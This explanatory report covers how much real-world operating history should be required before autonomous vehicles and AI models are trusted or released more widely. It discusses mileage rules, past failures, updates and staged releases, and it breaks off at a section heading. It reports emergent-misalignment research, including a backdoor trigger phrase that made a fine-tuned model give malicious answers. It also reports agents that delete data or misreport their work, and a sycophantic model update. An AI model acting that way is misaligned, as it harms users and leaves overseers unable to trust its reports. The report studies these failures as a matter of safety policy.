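Some regulators don't have a mileage requirement. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. The principles for judging them aim to make them at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. The Law Commissions, whose review led to the Act, recommended that companies submit a safety case. After authorisation, a named company is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and inspectors can investigate incidents. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so there is little experience with it yet.

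The US federal government has asked for even less. For nearly a decade, its road safety agency has encouraged companies to publish safety self-assessments. Inside Global Tech reports that these are voluntary and have mostly contained general descriptions, and that the agency neither approves nor comments on them.

Meeting California's minimum mileage cannot show that a car is as safe as a human driver. Even the larger minimum for trucks is too small. A truck could drive half a million driverless miles without a crash even if its crash rate were about three times that of the average American driver.

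However, 50,000 miles is enough to measure frequent events. If a car brakes hard once every 1,000 miles, it will do so about 50 times, which is enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 30%. It is also enough to identify a very bad system. A car that crashes every 5,000 miles would have about ten crashes before its company could apply for the next permit, and the department would see the reports.

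The mileage requirement tests the company as well as its cars. By the time it applies to deploy, a company has had to train safety drivers, staff a remote support centre, report its failures and deal with police and firefighters. A safety case can describe all of this convincingly before the company has done any of it. A fixed minimum also gives officials a clear reason to refuse when a company presses them for an early permit.

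To meet a much larger minimum, a company would need either a large test fleet, which would expose more of the public to an unproven car, or many years of testing before it could earn any fares. Rich companies could afford either option more easily than small ones. The additional miles would still provide little evidence about rare events unless the minimum rose to hundreds of millions of miles.

The main danger of a low mileage minimum is that people will mistake meeting it for proof of safety. If the department made that mistake, the rule could be worse than none, because the department would check mileage instead of making a difficult judgement about risk. The adopted rules guard against this by requiring a safety case and a separate decision on risk, though both depend on the department having enough expertise to challenge the companies.

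The rules may not last in their present form. When they came out, the California Teamsters union promised to sue, and some state and federal politicians promised to overturn them.

Waymo's freeway problem suggests that requiring tests of specific rare situations would be a cheaper improvement than requiring more miles. A company could stage twenty versions of a freeway closure on a test track within days, using cones, barriers, and police cars to block the lanes. California already requires testing under controlled conditions before a car goes on public roads, but it lets the company choose the situations.

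## Does a safety record still count after the system is changed?

California requires a company to drive more miles before extending its operating hours, but not before installing new driving software. A regulator has four broad options for the record of a changed system: restart it from zero, keep all of it, count part of it, or approve a range of changes in advance.

### Starting again

IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, has the strictest rule. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) explains that the standard allows past use as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical.

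They think an engineer could reasonably call this too severe. The standard calculations no longer apply after a change, but a small change seldom ruins a system's reliability, though it can. The old record is therefore still relevant, but less so than before, and it is hard to work out how much less.

Restarting the record after a change can also leave a regulator with very little evidence. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) points out that the old version may have run for many years in many copies, while tests of the new version before release will usually be far shorter. A product that changes every three months could never complete a one-year record.

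### Keeping the whole record: Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. The fault was in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's software was practically the same as on the Ariane 4, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

One part of this software aligned the unit before launch. It had no purpose in flight, but on earlier Arianes it kept running for a while after lift-off so that controllers could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the engineers kept it, and the Board presumed that they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

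Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 early in its flight. After about 37 seconds, a number related to that speed exceeded 32,767, the largest value that fits in the 16-bit format the program was converting it to, and the navigation unit shut down. Its backup ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The flight computer then read the failed unit's error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered off course and broke apart.

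The engineers had looked for errors of this kind and found seven variables that might cause one. They protected four and left the other three as they were to save computing capacity, believing that those values could not grow too large. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, and nobody tested the unit on a simulated Ariane 5 flight, which would have exposed the fault. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board saw "a definite risk" in assuming that use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment.

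Ariane 5 reused Ariane 4's alignment software on a different flight path. More Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the problem, because Ariane 4 didn't reach Ariane 5's speeds while the alignment program was running.

### Keeping the whole record: Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated cancer with radiation. Leveson's *Medical Devices* describes how its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), reused software from two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. Those machines also had hardware interlocks, which stop the beam if something is out of place, but AECL replaced many of these with software checks on the Therac-25. It installed only 11 Therac-25s, and between June 1985 and January 1987 they massively overdosed six people.

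Two of the overdoses happened in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986, and both patients died. In each case the operator had typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electron. If an operator made the correction fast enough, the machine could set some parts for one type of beam and some for the other.

The Therac-20 had the same bug as the Therac-25. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that a physicist in Chicago found it after noticing that his Therac-20 blew fuses, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began to use it. The students edited the settings in unusual ways, which triggered the bug, but the machine's protective circuits kept the beam off. The Therac-20's record without such overdoses therefore reflected the software and the circuits together, just as a test car's record reflects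 both the car and its safety driver. If somebody had logged the blown fuses as failures and looked for the cause, they might have found the bug before it hurt anyone.

The Therac-25's own record was not much better evidence of safety. The Tyler centre had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. By the rule of three, that excludes only accident rates above about one in 170 patients. The operator had also become faster at typing with practice, so many of the early treatments may have been entered too slowly to trigger the bug.

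After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL modified the machines and told users that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. A few months later, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed strange red stripes on her skin after an overdose. The staff did not believe that she had received one, partly because of AECL's figure.

Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system in which people use the software, not of the software itself. Heavy use elsewhere doesn't make reused software safe. The 737 MAX was a later example, since nobody could tell from the long record of earlier 737s how MCAS would behave.

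### Approving heart implants as changes

Regulators often let manufacturers rely on a product's old safety record after a change, because most changes are small and a full review of each would be slow. In the United States, the maker of a high-risk device such as a pacemaker needs an original approval and can then ask the FDA to approve changes through "supplements".

*FDA Approval of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices via Original and Supplement Premarket Approval Pathways, 1979-2012* (Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, 2014) counted 77 original approvals for pacemakers, defibrillators and similar implants, and 5,829 supplements to them, with a median of 50 per original approval. Many supplements concerned manufacturing, but 37% changed the design. Of 64 supplements for significant changes that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2012, only 15 included new data from patients.

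Each of these decisions may have been reasonable by itself, but small risks add up. If 50 independent changes each have a 99% chance of doing no harm, the chance that none does harm is only 61%.

The study counted approvals, not injuries, so it doesn't show how often this went wrong. One well-known failure is the Sprint Fidelis, a thin wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart. Medtronic brought it to market in 2004 through a supplement, without a clinical trial. The wires turned out to be prone to fracture, and a fractured wire could give a patient needless shocks or fail to deliver a needed one. By the time Medtronic stopped selling the wire in 2007, doctors had implanted about 268,000.

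### Counting part of the record

Many rules let a developer rely on an older system if the new one is no worse. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples. The FDA has a simplified process for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French law requires that changes to a railway leave it at least as safe as before. But before this paper, nobody had worked out mathematically how sure an assessor must be that the new system is no worse, or what conclusions that belief justifies.

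Let φ be the assessor's confidence that the new version fails no more often than the old one. Suppose that somebody knows the old version's failure probability, p, exactly. In the worst case that fits these beliefs, the new version fails as often as the old one with probability φ, and fails every time with probability 1 − φ. The expected chance that it fails on its first trial is then

φp + (1 − φ)

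If p is one in 10,000 and φ is 99%, this comes to about 1%, a hundred times the old rate. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% doubt about the change, which a longer record for the old version would not reduce.

A few trials of the new version rule out this extreme case, and the worst case is again a version just good enough to pass the tests so far. For the same reason, Littlewood and colleagues warn against reusing beliefs about the old version unchanged as the prior for the new one, even when the new one is certainly better. An improvement might turn a system that would have failed in testing into one that passes the tests and fails later.

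### What 1,000 old scenarios are worth

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply this approach, with assumed figures, to a car that drives in one city all year. The car has a clean record from autumn and winter, and an assessor wants to know how much that record counts in spring and summer. Adverse scenarios are less common in the warmer months, so the assessor is 90% confident that the car's failure rate will be no higher then. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000. The assessor needs to support only the weaker claim that it fails in no more than one scenario in 1,000.

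In this example, 1,000 clean scenarios from the cold season could replace about 120 from the warm season. With 200 clean warm-season scenarios already on record, adding the 1,000 cold-season ones raised confidence in the claim from 84.4% to 89.9%. The benefit then levels off because, however well the car does in the cold season, there is still a 10% doubt about whether it does at least as well in the warm season.

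The figure of 120 depends on the assessor's beliefs and on the target, so it is not a general exchange rate. It also assumes that only the car's surroundings change, so software updates need a separate calculation, which earlier papers provide.

### When the software changes

Zhao and colleagues considered a car whose old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If we were already 90% confident that this version was a hundred times safer than a human, the record supports 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The company then installs new software. The table shows how many miles the new version must drive without a death to support the same claim. The 95% row applies their formula to a case they did not report.

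| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 95% | About 73 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The old record carries over in full only if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse. If the assessor is 95% confident of this, the new version has to drive slightly farther than the old one did, and at 80% confidence it has to drive more than twice as far. Ignoring the old version would not help, because it needed only 69 million miles thanks to the assessor's strong initial confidence in its design. The assessor's confidence in the new version rests only on the belief that it is probably no worse than the old one.

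A longer record for the old version can even reduce confidence in the new one. If the old version goes on to drive billions of miles without a death, it must be extremely safe. But the assessor's stated belief doesn't rule out that the new version is dangerous in exactly the cases where the old one is extremely safe, and the long record makes those cases more probable.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues avoid this by requiring a stronger belief, which they call "unconditional improvement": the new version is no worse with probability φ, however good the old one turns out to be. A longer record for the old version then always helps, but it can't raise confidence in the new version above φ before the new version has run. If φ is 95%, for example, even an endless clean record for the old version supports at most 95% confidence in the new one at that stage.

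An old safety record can still save a lot of testing after a change. Suppose an assessor starts out 80% confident that the new version fails no more than once in 10,000 trials, and wants 99% confidence that it fails no more than once in 1,000. Without an old record, this takes about 3,560 clean trials. With a very long old record and 95% confidence in the change, the formula gives about 1,830.

### Where confidence in a change comes from

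The stronger belief is easiest to defend when engineers add a safety device and leave the rest of the system unchanged. Salako and colleagues give the example of an independent monitor that can also trigger the safety action. The combined system should fail only when the old system would have failed too. Repairing a known fault supports the belief nearly as well, though repairs sometimes introduce new faults.

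The old system's safety record counts for less when engineers build a replacement from scratch, even if they use better methods. The old system may have turned out better than its methods usually produce, and the new one worse. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues add that a change meant to improve performance may not improve safety.

A filter that can only block dangerous answers from an unchanged AI model is like the added monitor. A newly trained model is much more like the replacement built from scratch.

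Salako and colleagues would base φ on how often similar changes, approved in a similar way, have made a system less reliable. This takes a long history. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for past successes, 95% confidence that the next update will be harmless would require 18 harmless updates in a row, and 99% confidence would require 98. Somebody must also be able to tell that the earlier updates were harmless. Some updates are not, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI had to withdraw in 2025.

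Partial credit also depends on good records. Salako and Muhammad describe a log that records the software version and driving conditions for each decision by a car's safety monitor.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA lets makers of AI medical devices get some future changes approved along with the device itself. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan", an arrangement that Congress wrote into law in December 2022. The FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI devices, from December 2024, asks for three things:

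- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests, the results a new version must achieve, and how the update will reach users
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another

The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. A change outside the plan has to go through the usual process, and the manufacturer cannot use the plan to give the device a new purpose.

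For example, a company that sells software for detecting strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from more types of scanner. The plan could require each new version to miss no more strokes than the last on a set of scans the developers have never used for training. If a version fails, the company can't release it under the plan.

California's rules set no such result for updates to driving software. Advance plans also avoid the main weakness of supplements for heart implants, because the permission includes the tests.

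The plans were already in use before the law was passed. In February 2020 the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, together with a plan for later modifications. Authorising a plan means that the agency found the proposed tests acceptable. Somebody would still have to compare results from one version to the next to learn whether patients fare as well with the updated versions.

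Advance approval of changes suits a device with one task and a known right answer. The developer of a general-purpose model could write a plan for routine changes, such as rewording the model's standing instructions. Writing one for the next major model would be much harder, because the developer doesn't yet know everything that model will be able to do.

### Small changes to language models

Both partial credit and advance approval require somebody to predict what a change will affect. With language models, this can go badly wrong.

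In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to requests for coding help with insecure code and doesn't mention the security holes. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were "misaligned", such as malicious advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions they had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%.

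For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned one model on secure code and another on the same insecure code, but with the user explicitly requesting it for a computer security class. Neither model became broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone does not explain the effect. The assistant's intentions, as implied by the examples, seem to have mattered.

In another version of the experiment, the model learned to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. It then gave misaligned answers to about half of the selected questions when they included the phrase, and less than 0.1% of the time when they didn't. An operating record from users who never typed the phrase would have shown almost no misaligned answers.

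In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in very small models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI restored good behaviour by fine-tuning on only a few hundred harmless examples.

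These researchers chose harmful training data on purpose, so their rates don't estimate how often ordinary updates go wrong. A change this large is also easy to detect if the developer asks the right questions. If a fifth of the answers to those questions are bad, 20 answers have a 99% chance of including at least one bad one. But a developer who thought the fine-tuning affected only code might test only code, and then count a long record of harmless conversations towards a model that no longer behaved that way.

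A developer should therefore repeat a broad set of tests after every update, even a narrow one, and not just test the behaviour it meant to change. This will quickly catch problems that are common, but not those that are very rare.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has a rule that resembles "no worse than before". Developers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, which may pose "systemic risks" such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers who sign the chapter must normally evaluate these models themselves and also have independent outside experts evaluate them. They can skip the outside evaluation for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older "safe reference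 model".

The older model must normally have undergone the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result. The developer must also know enough about how the model works and what protects it, and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant capability tests, although the developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. And the new model must have no known difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk.

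The second condition keeps the exemption narrow, because a new flagship is usually more capable than the last one and so will often fail the condition for the risks that matter most. The exemption better suits smaller, cheaper models and modest updates. Comparing each model with one that has been through the full assessment also makes it less likely that small increases in risk will build up unnoticed over many updates, as they could with heart implants.

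The code does not require the reference model to have a minimum operating history, and the developer does not have to state how confident it is that the new model is no worse. Under the mathematics of partial credit, this confidence appears to matter a great deal. A developer that is 99% sure and one that is 80% sure may both judge that their model qualifies, but the first has much stronger grounds for relying on what it knows about the old model.

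### How long does a model stay current?

A model may have only a few months to build a safety record before its developer releases a newer version. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, Opus 4.1 on 5 August, Opus 4.5 on 24 November and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. The first three were the latest Opus model for 75, 111 and 73 days respectively, an average of 86.

An airline once needed 12 months of experience before it could operate 120-minute ETOPS flights, which is more than four times as long as a chatbot developer keeps a model before replacing it. If the developer needed 300 days to collect enough clean conversations, it would have replaced the model three times by then.

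Partial credit could shorten the wait, but only if the developer is very sure of each update. Suppose the first version takes 60 days to complete its record, and the proportions in Zhao and colleagues' example hold. The next version would need about 17 days if the developer were 99% confident that it was no worse, 63 days at 95%, and 148 days at 80%. If the developer releases a new model every 86 days, that leaves about ten weeks of use after the record is complete at 99% confidence, and about three weeks at 95%. At 80%, the developer would replace the model before completing its record. These figures also depend on strong prior confidence in the first version, which is hard to justify for a general-purpose model.

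Developers often keep old versions of a model available for months after releasing a new one, so a hospital or a bank could stay with a version that has a longer record. It would then miss the new version's improvements, including any fixes for faults that the old version's record had revealed.

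## How do AI developers stage the release of new models?

The staged rollout of an AI model can have up to six stages, usually in the order below. No law fixes the order, and a developer may skip a stage, combine two or stop partway.

### From the developer's staff to downloadable weights

| Stage | Who has access | What the developer can learn | Can it withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | How the model handles the company's work | Yes |
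| Outside testers | Specialist groups and government institutes | What experts can make the model do | Yes |
| Selected partners | Organisations the developer picks | How it does in a few companies' real work | Yes |
| Vetted users | People whose applications the developer accepts | The same, for more users and tasks | Yes |
| General public | Anyone with an account | Almost every kind of use, including misuse | Yes, though customers may depend on it |
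| Downloadable weights | Anyone | Only what people choose to report | No |

Outside testers add little to an operating history because they spend their time trying to provoke failures. Partners produce the first record of ordinary use outside the developer.

Most of the strongest models never reach the last stage, the public release of their weights. A developer can't try this stage on a small scale, because a single leak has the same effect as a full release. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted them online for anyone to download.

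A developer that plans to publish a model's weights needs evidence about its safety before release. In August 2025, before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They judged that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. Ordinary use of the unaltered model would not have shown how dangerous it could be made.

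### GPT-2, released in four sizes

In 2019, OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2's weights by publishing smaller versions of the model first. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February, could continue a news story for several paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam in bulk, so at first it published only a version with 124 million weights. Versions with 355 million weights followed in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion on 5 November. *Too dangerous to release*, an article about a much later restricted model, notes that GPT-2 had very little capability by today's standards.

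Between stages, OpenAI shared the larger versions with outside research groups and reported their findings and its own. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's text was. The 774-million-parameter version averaged 6.72 out of 10 and the full model 6.91, and OpenAI gave this small difference as one reason to publish the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which the company thought was too low to rely on alone. OpenAI also reported seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

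Only the finding about misuse came from a record of public use, and that record was weak evidence. People ran GPT-2 on their own computers, so OpenAI could find misuse only if somebody discussed it in public or recognised the output. The record also covered only smaller models than the one OpenAI was about to publish, and a larger model may attract users who had no interest in a smaller one.

OpenAI didn't entirely control the timetable. In August 2019 two computer science graduates published their own full-size model, so withholding the original longer would have protected less than it had in February.

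Still, OpenAI had listed evidence of real use among the factors it would consider at each stage, and it spread the four releases over almost nine months. It never said how much use without serious misuse would be enough.

### Mythos and Fable

In April 2026, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos, only to selected partners, according to The Information. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Many of the partners make or maintain widely used programs, so they could fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable tool.

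*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the company had held Mythos back for four months. That is longer than Opus 4, 4.1 or 4.5 stayed the newest Opus model. Anthropic was waiting for better safeguards, not for a certain amount of use by the partners. In its April announcement, it said it would first try new safeguards on a less capable Opus model, where a failure would do less harm, so it could improve them before offering models as capable as Mythos more widely.

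This is fairly close to an operating history requirement, because what Anthropic learned from real use would affect a later release. But the history covers the safeguards, and Anthropic did not say how long the safeguards had to work or how many failures it would tolerate.

Limiting access also means that fewer people can check the developer's reasons. *Too dangerous to release* points out that researchers without access to Mythos could not easily tell whether all of Anthropic's fears were justified. However, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought the model was a "big deal".

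By November 2026 Anthropic was offering one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to its announcement, Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

Under this arrangement, vetted use is no longer a step toward public release, so a year without incidents among Mythos's users wouldn't by itself open Mythos to the public. Anthropic also can't simply add the two records together. Fable's record reflects both the model and its safeguards, so it is weak evidence of how the same model behaves for people who use it with fewer restrictions.

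### GPT-5.6 and the government's list

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, citing security concerns, asked OpenAI in June 2026 to give GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI had reason to take the request seriously. That same month, the government had put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic had to take the models offline even though it disputed the order, according to Fortune (2026). President Trump had also signed an executive order telling federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before a wider release.

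OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June. It gave 20 partners access, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving them "customer by customer", according to Quartz. OpenAI had already spent several weeks attacking the model to find weaknesses and planned to keep testing during the preview. On 9 July it released all three versions of GPT-5.6 broadly, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported.

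If all 20 partners used the model every day of the 13-day preview, they accumulated 260 partner-days of use. By the rule of three, going that long without a particular failure rules out only rates above about one in 87 partner-days. A failure at that rate would happen more than ten times a day among a thousand partners. Counting tasks instead would give a tighter bound per task, since a large company may run thousands in a day, but the bound would apply only to the kinds of work those 20 partners do.

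OpenAI said the wider release would come "in the coming weeks" but didn't specify how much use the model needed first. The preview may well have helped the government test the model's security, but as an operating history it had no required length or published standard for passing.

OpenAI accepted the arrangement but, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, said such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that the company took the step because it considered this the strongest path to wider availability within weeks.

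The point about defenders is a good one, since attackers don't wait for government approval, but it mainly supports giving defenders access first. Anthropic had done that with Mythos, and officials could have done the same with GPT-5.6. OpenAI also had an obvious commercial interest in selling its model to everyone sooner.

A stronger objection is that approving customers one by one gives officials a say in which businesses get a valuable tool before their competitors. Without a published standard, a company cannot know what it has to show, and the public cannot know why the restriction ended. Under California's mileage rule, a company at least knows when it may apply for the next permit, although meeting the rule proves little about rare crashes.

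### What moves a model to the next stage?

The largest developers publish safety frameworks explaining how they will handle models that could cause catastrophic harm. Broadly, each company names some dangerous abilities, tests each new model for them, and requires stronger safeguards if the model has them or comes close.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new kinds of severe harm, so OpenAI needs safeguards during development. A group of senior staff reviews the tests and safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

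The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties a model's release to "critical capability levels". The company runs "early warning" tests to check whether a model is approaching one of these levels. If a model reaches one, staff must write a safety case, and a body within the company must accept it before general release. For some AI research abilities, the framework also calls for a safety case before large-scale internal use.

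Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally assigned each model an "AI Safety Level", which determined the protections it needed. Anthropic applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help somebody make a weapon of mass destruction. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy, dropping a promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind and relying more on regular public reports about risk. The policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up the company's research. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Anthropic announced in November that its AI meets this threshold.

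A condition for moving to the next stage can rest on several kinds of evidence:

| Condition | What meeting it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | What the model can do when experts push it | Google DeepMind's early warning tests |
| Safeguards | That protections have resisted the attacks people tried | Anthropic's pause on general releases |
| Date | That time has passed | Anthropic's 14-day wait |
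| Government approval | That officials are satisfied | GPT-5.6's preview |
| Record of use | How often the model failed in real work | None with a stated minimum |

None of the three frameworks, in the versions described here, requires a model to reach a minimum number of users, conversations or tasks before its developer releases it more widely. For example, Constantin reports that Anthropic stopped general releases of new frontier models (the most capable ones) until it improves its misuse classifiers, which are separate programs that look for dangerous requests and answers. The pause will end when the classifiers are better, regardless of how much partners have used the new models without incident.

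Real use matters in the frameworks mostly after release. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, for instance, required the company to decide in advance what evidence would show that its strongest safeguards were working, and to review that evidence regularly. Such monitoring can lead a developer to tighten its safeguards or withdraw a model, but it doesn't require the developer to wait before the next stage.

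It makes sense to rely on capability tests because the frameworks deal mainly with very rare and very large harms, which developers could not measure through a limited release. A few biologists who question a model for a week may find out a lot about whether it could help a terrorist, which developers cannot learn from a million users who ask for recipes.

But the same tests poorly predict how often an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with tools, deletes the wrong files or misreports what it has done. Those failures happen often enough to be counted, and they depend on what people ask for and which tools they connect. For these failures, it would be useful to require a record of use among partners, which the frameworks now leave to the developer's judgement.

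Recent proposals from the companies would strengthen the existing approach instead of requiring a record of use. On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that passing each new capability threshold should require proof of sufficient safeguards. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports this and a similar suggestion by Amodei, who wants the government to block models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Several bills in Congress would give such decisions legal force.

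Deciding what counts as sufficient is difficult. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) supports giving the government power to block releases, but expects disputed judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is still so weak. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group Lifland writes for, would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which is easier to measure.

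### Anthropic's 14-day wait

The nearest thing to a required minimum is a waiting period before a company uses a new model internally. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) calls for "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research, which aims to make future models more capable.

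The commitment, which Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, rules out only this one use. During the 14 days, Anthropic may test the model's safety, have it search for security flaws or let staff use it for ordinary business. It also does not forbid giving the model to customers, although the separate pause on general releases currently limits that.

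Amodei calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has not named a test result or incident that would extend the wait for a particular model. But it has separately postponed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest part of training) from November to at least January, and will extend that delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

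The commitment also doesn't define how much better a model must be to "advance" the frontier, or when training ends, although developers often keep fine-tuning a model while staff are already using it. The boundary of capabilities research is also unclear, because if a new model makes the company's programming tools faster, everyone who designs future models with those tools benefits. The commitment doesn't require any particular test during the 14 days or assign anyone to check that Anthropic has kept to it.

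A proposal posted on the forum LessWrong earlier that month would settle some of these questions. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a legal minimum testing period that starts at 10 days and might rise to 90. The developer would send an auditor a "hash", a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. Until the period ended, staff could use that version only for safety testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early to deal with a specific incident.

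The hash ties the waiting period to one version, so a developer could not test one model for ten days and then deploy a different one. According to the post, the period might have to grow because some problems take longer to find, namely those that appear only when a model works on long tasks, remembers earlier sessions or cooperates with many copies of itself.

Even this stricter version sets the wait in days, however much the model is used. Anthropic could keep its present promise by leaving the new model switched off for two weeks. The post also mentions waiting until the developer meets some condition, and an operating history requirement would be one such condition. If Anthropic gave the model 10,000 supervised tasks a day for those two weeks and saw no serious failure, it would have a clean record of 140,000 tasks. By the rule of three, that would rule out a serious failure rate above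 about one in 47,000 on similar tasks.

Most of the public argument has been about how much time the wait provides. Amodei's proposed law would set a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Häggström assumes that AI escapes human control after six more generations of models, in which case six 14-day waits would delay this by only 84 days. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer period unless its competitors do too.

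The delays estimated with computer models of AI progress are also modest. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, applied to every new model from now on, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60-to-90-day wait by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They calculate that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would arrive 37 days later with a 14-day wait and 126 days later with a 60-day wait. These figures depend on many uncertain assumptions about how fast AI can improve itself.

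Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The small delay is a weakness if the aim is to slow AI down. But it is a reason to wait longer when a developer wants to learn how a new model behaves before relying on it, because the developer loses little by working with the older model during testing.

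## What have limited AI releases caught, and what have they missed?

Limited releases have caught failures that were fairly common and that somebody was looking for. They have missed failures that the developer didn't measure and failures too rare to appear among a few users. In two of the cases below, the developer saw signs of trouble before the release and went ahead.

| Case | Who had access | Time until the developer recognised the problem | What revealed it | Would a longer or larger trial have caught it? |
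|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | ChatGPT's users, about 500 million a week | About 3 days | User feedback and internal signals | Probably not with the same measurements |
| Bing chat, February 2023 | Preview users in over 169 countries | About a week | Users' long chats | The preview caught it |
| Mental-health emergencies, October 2025 | About 800 million users a week | Estimates came nearly 3 years after ChatGPT's launch | Classifying conversations | Only a very large trial that counted them |
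| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Some OpenAI staff | Not published | Monitored internal use | Internal use caught it |
| GPT-5.6 deleting data, July 2026 | Staff and partners, then the public | Before release for the general tendency, days after for one specific fault | Internal monitoring, then developers' complaints | Perhaps, if partners had used the riskiest settings |

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

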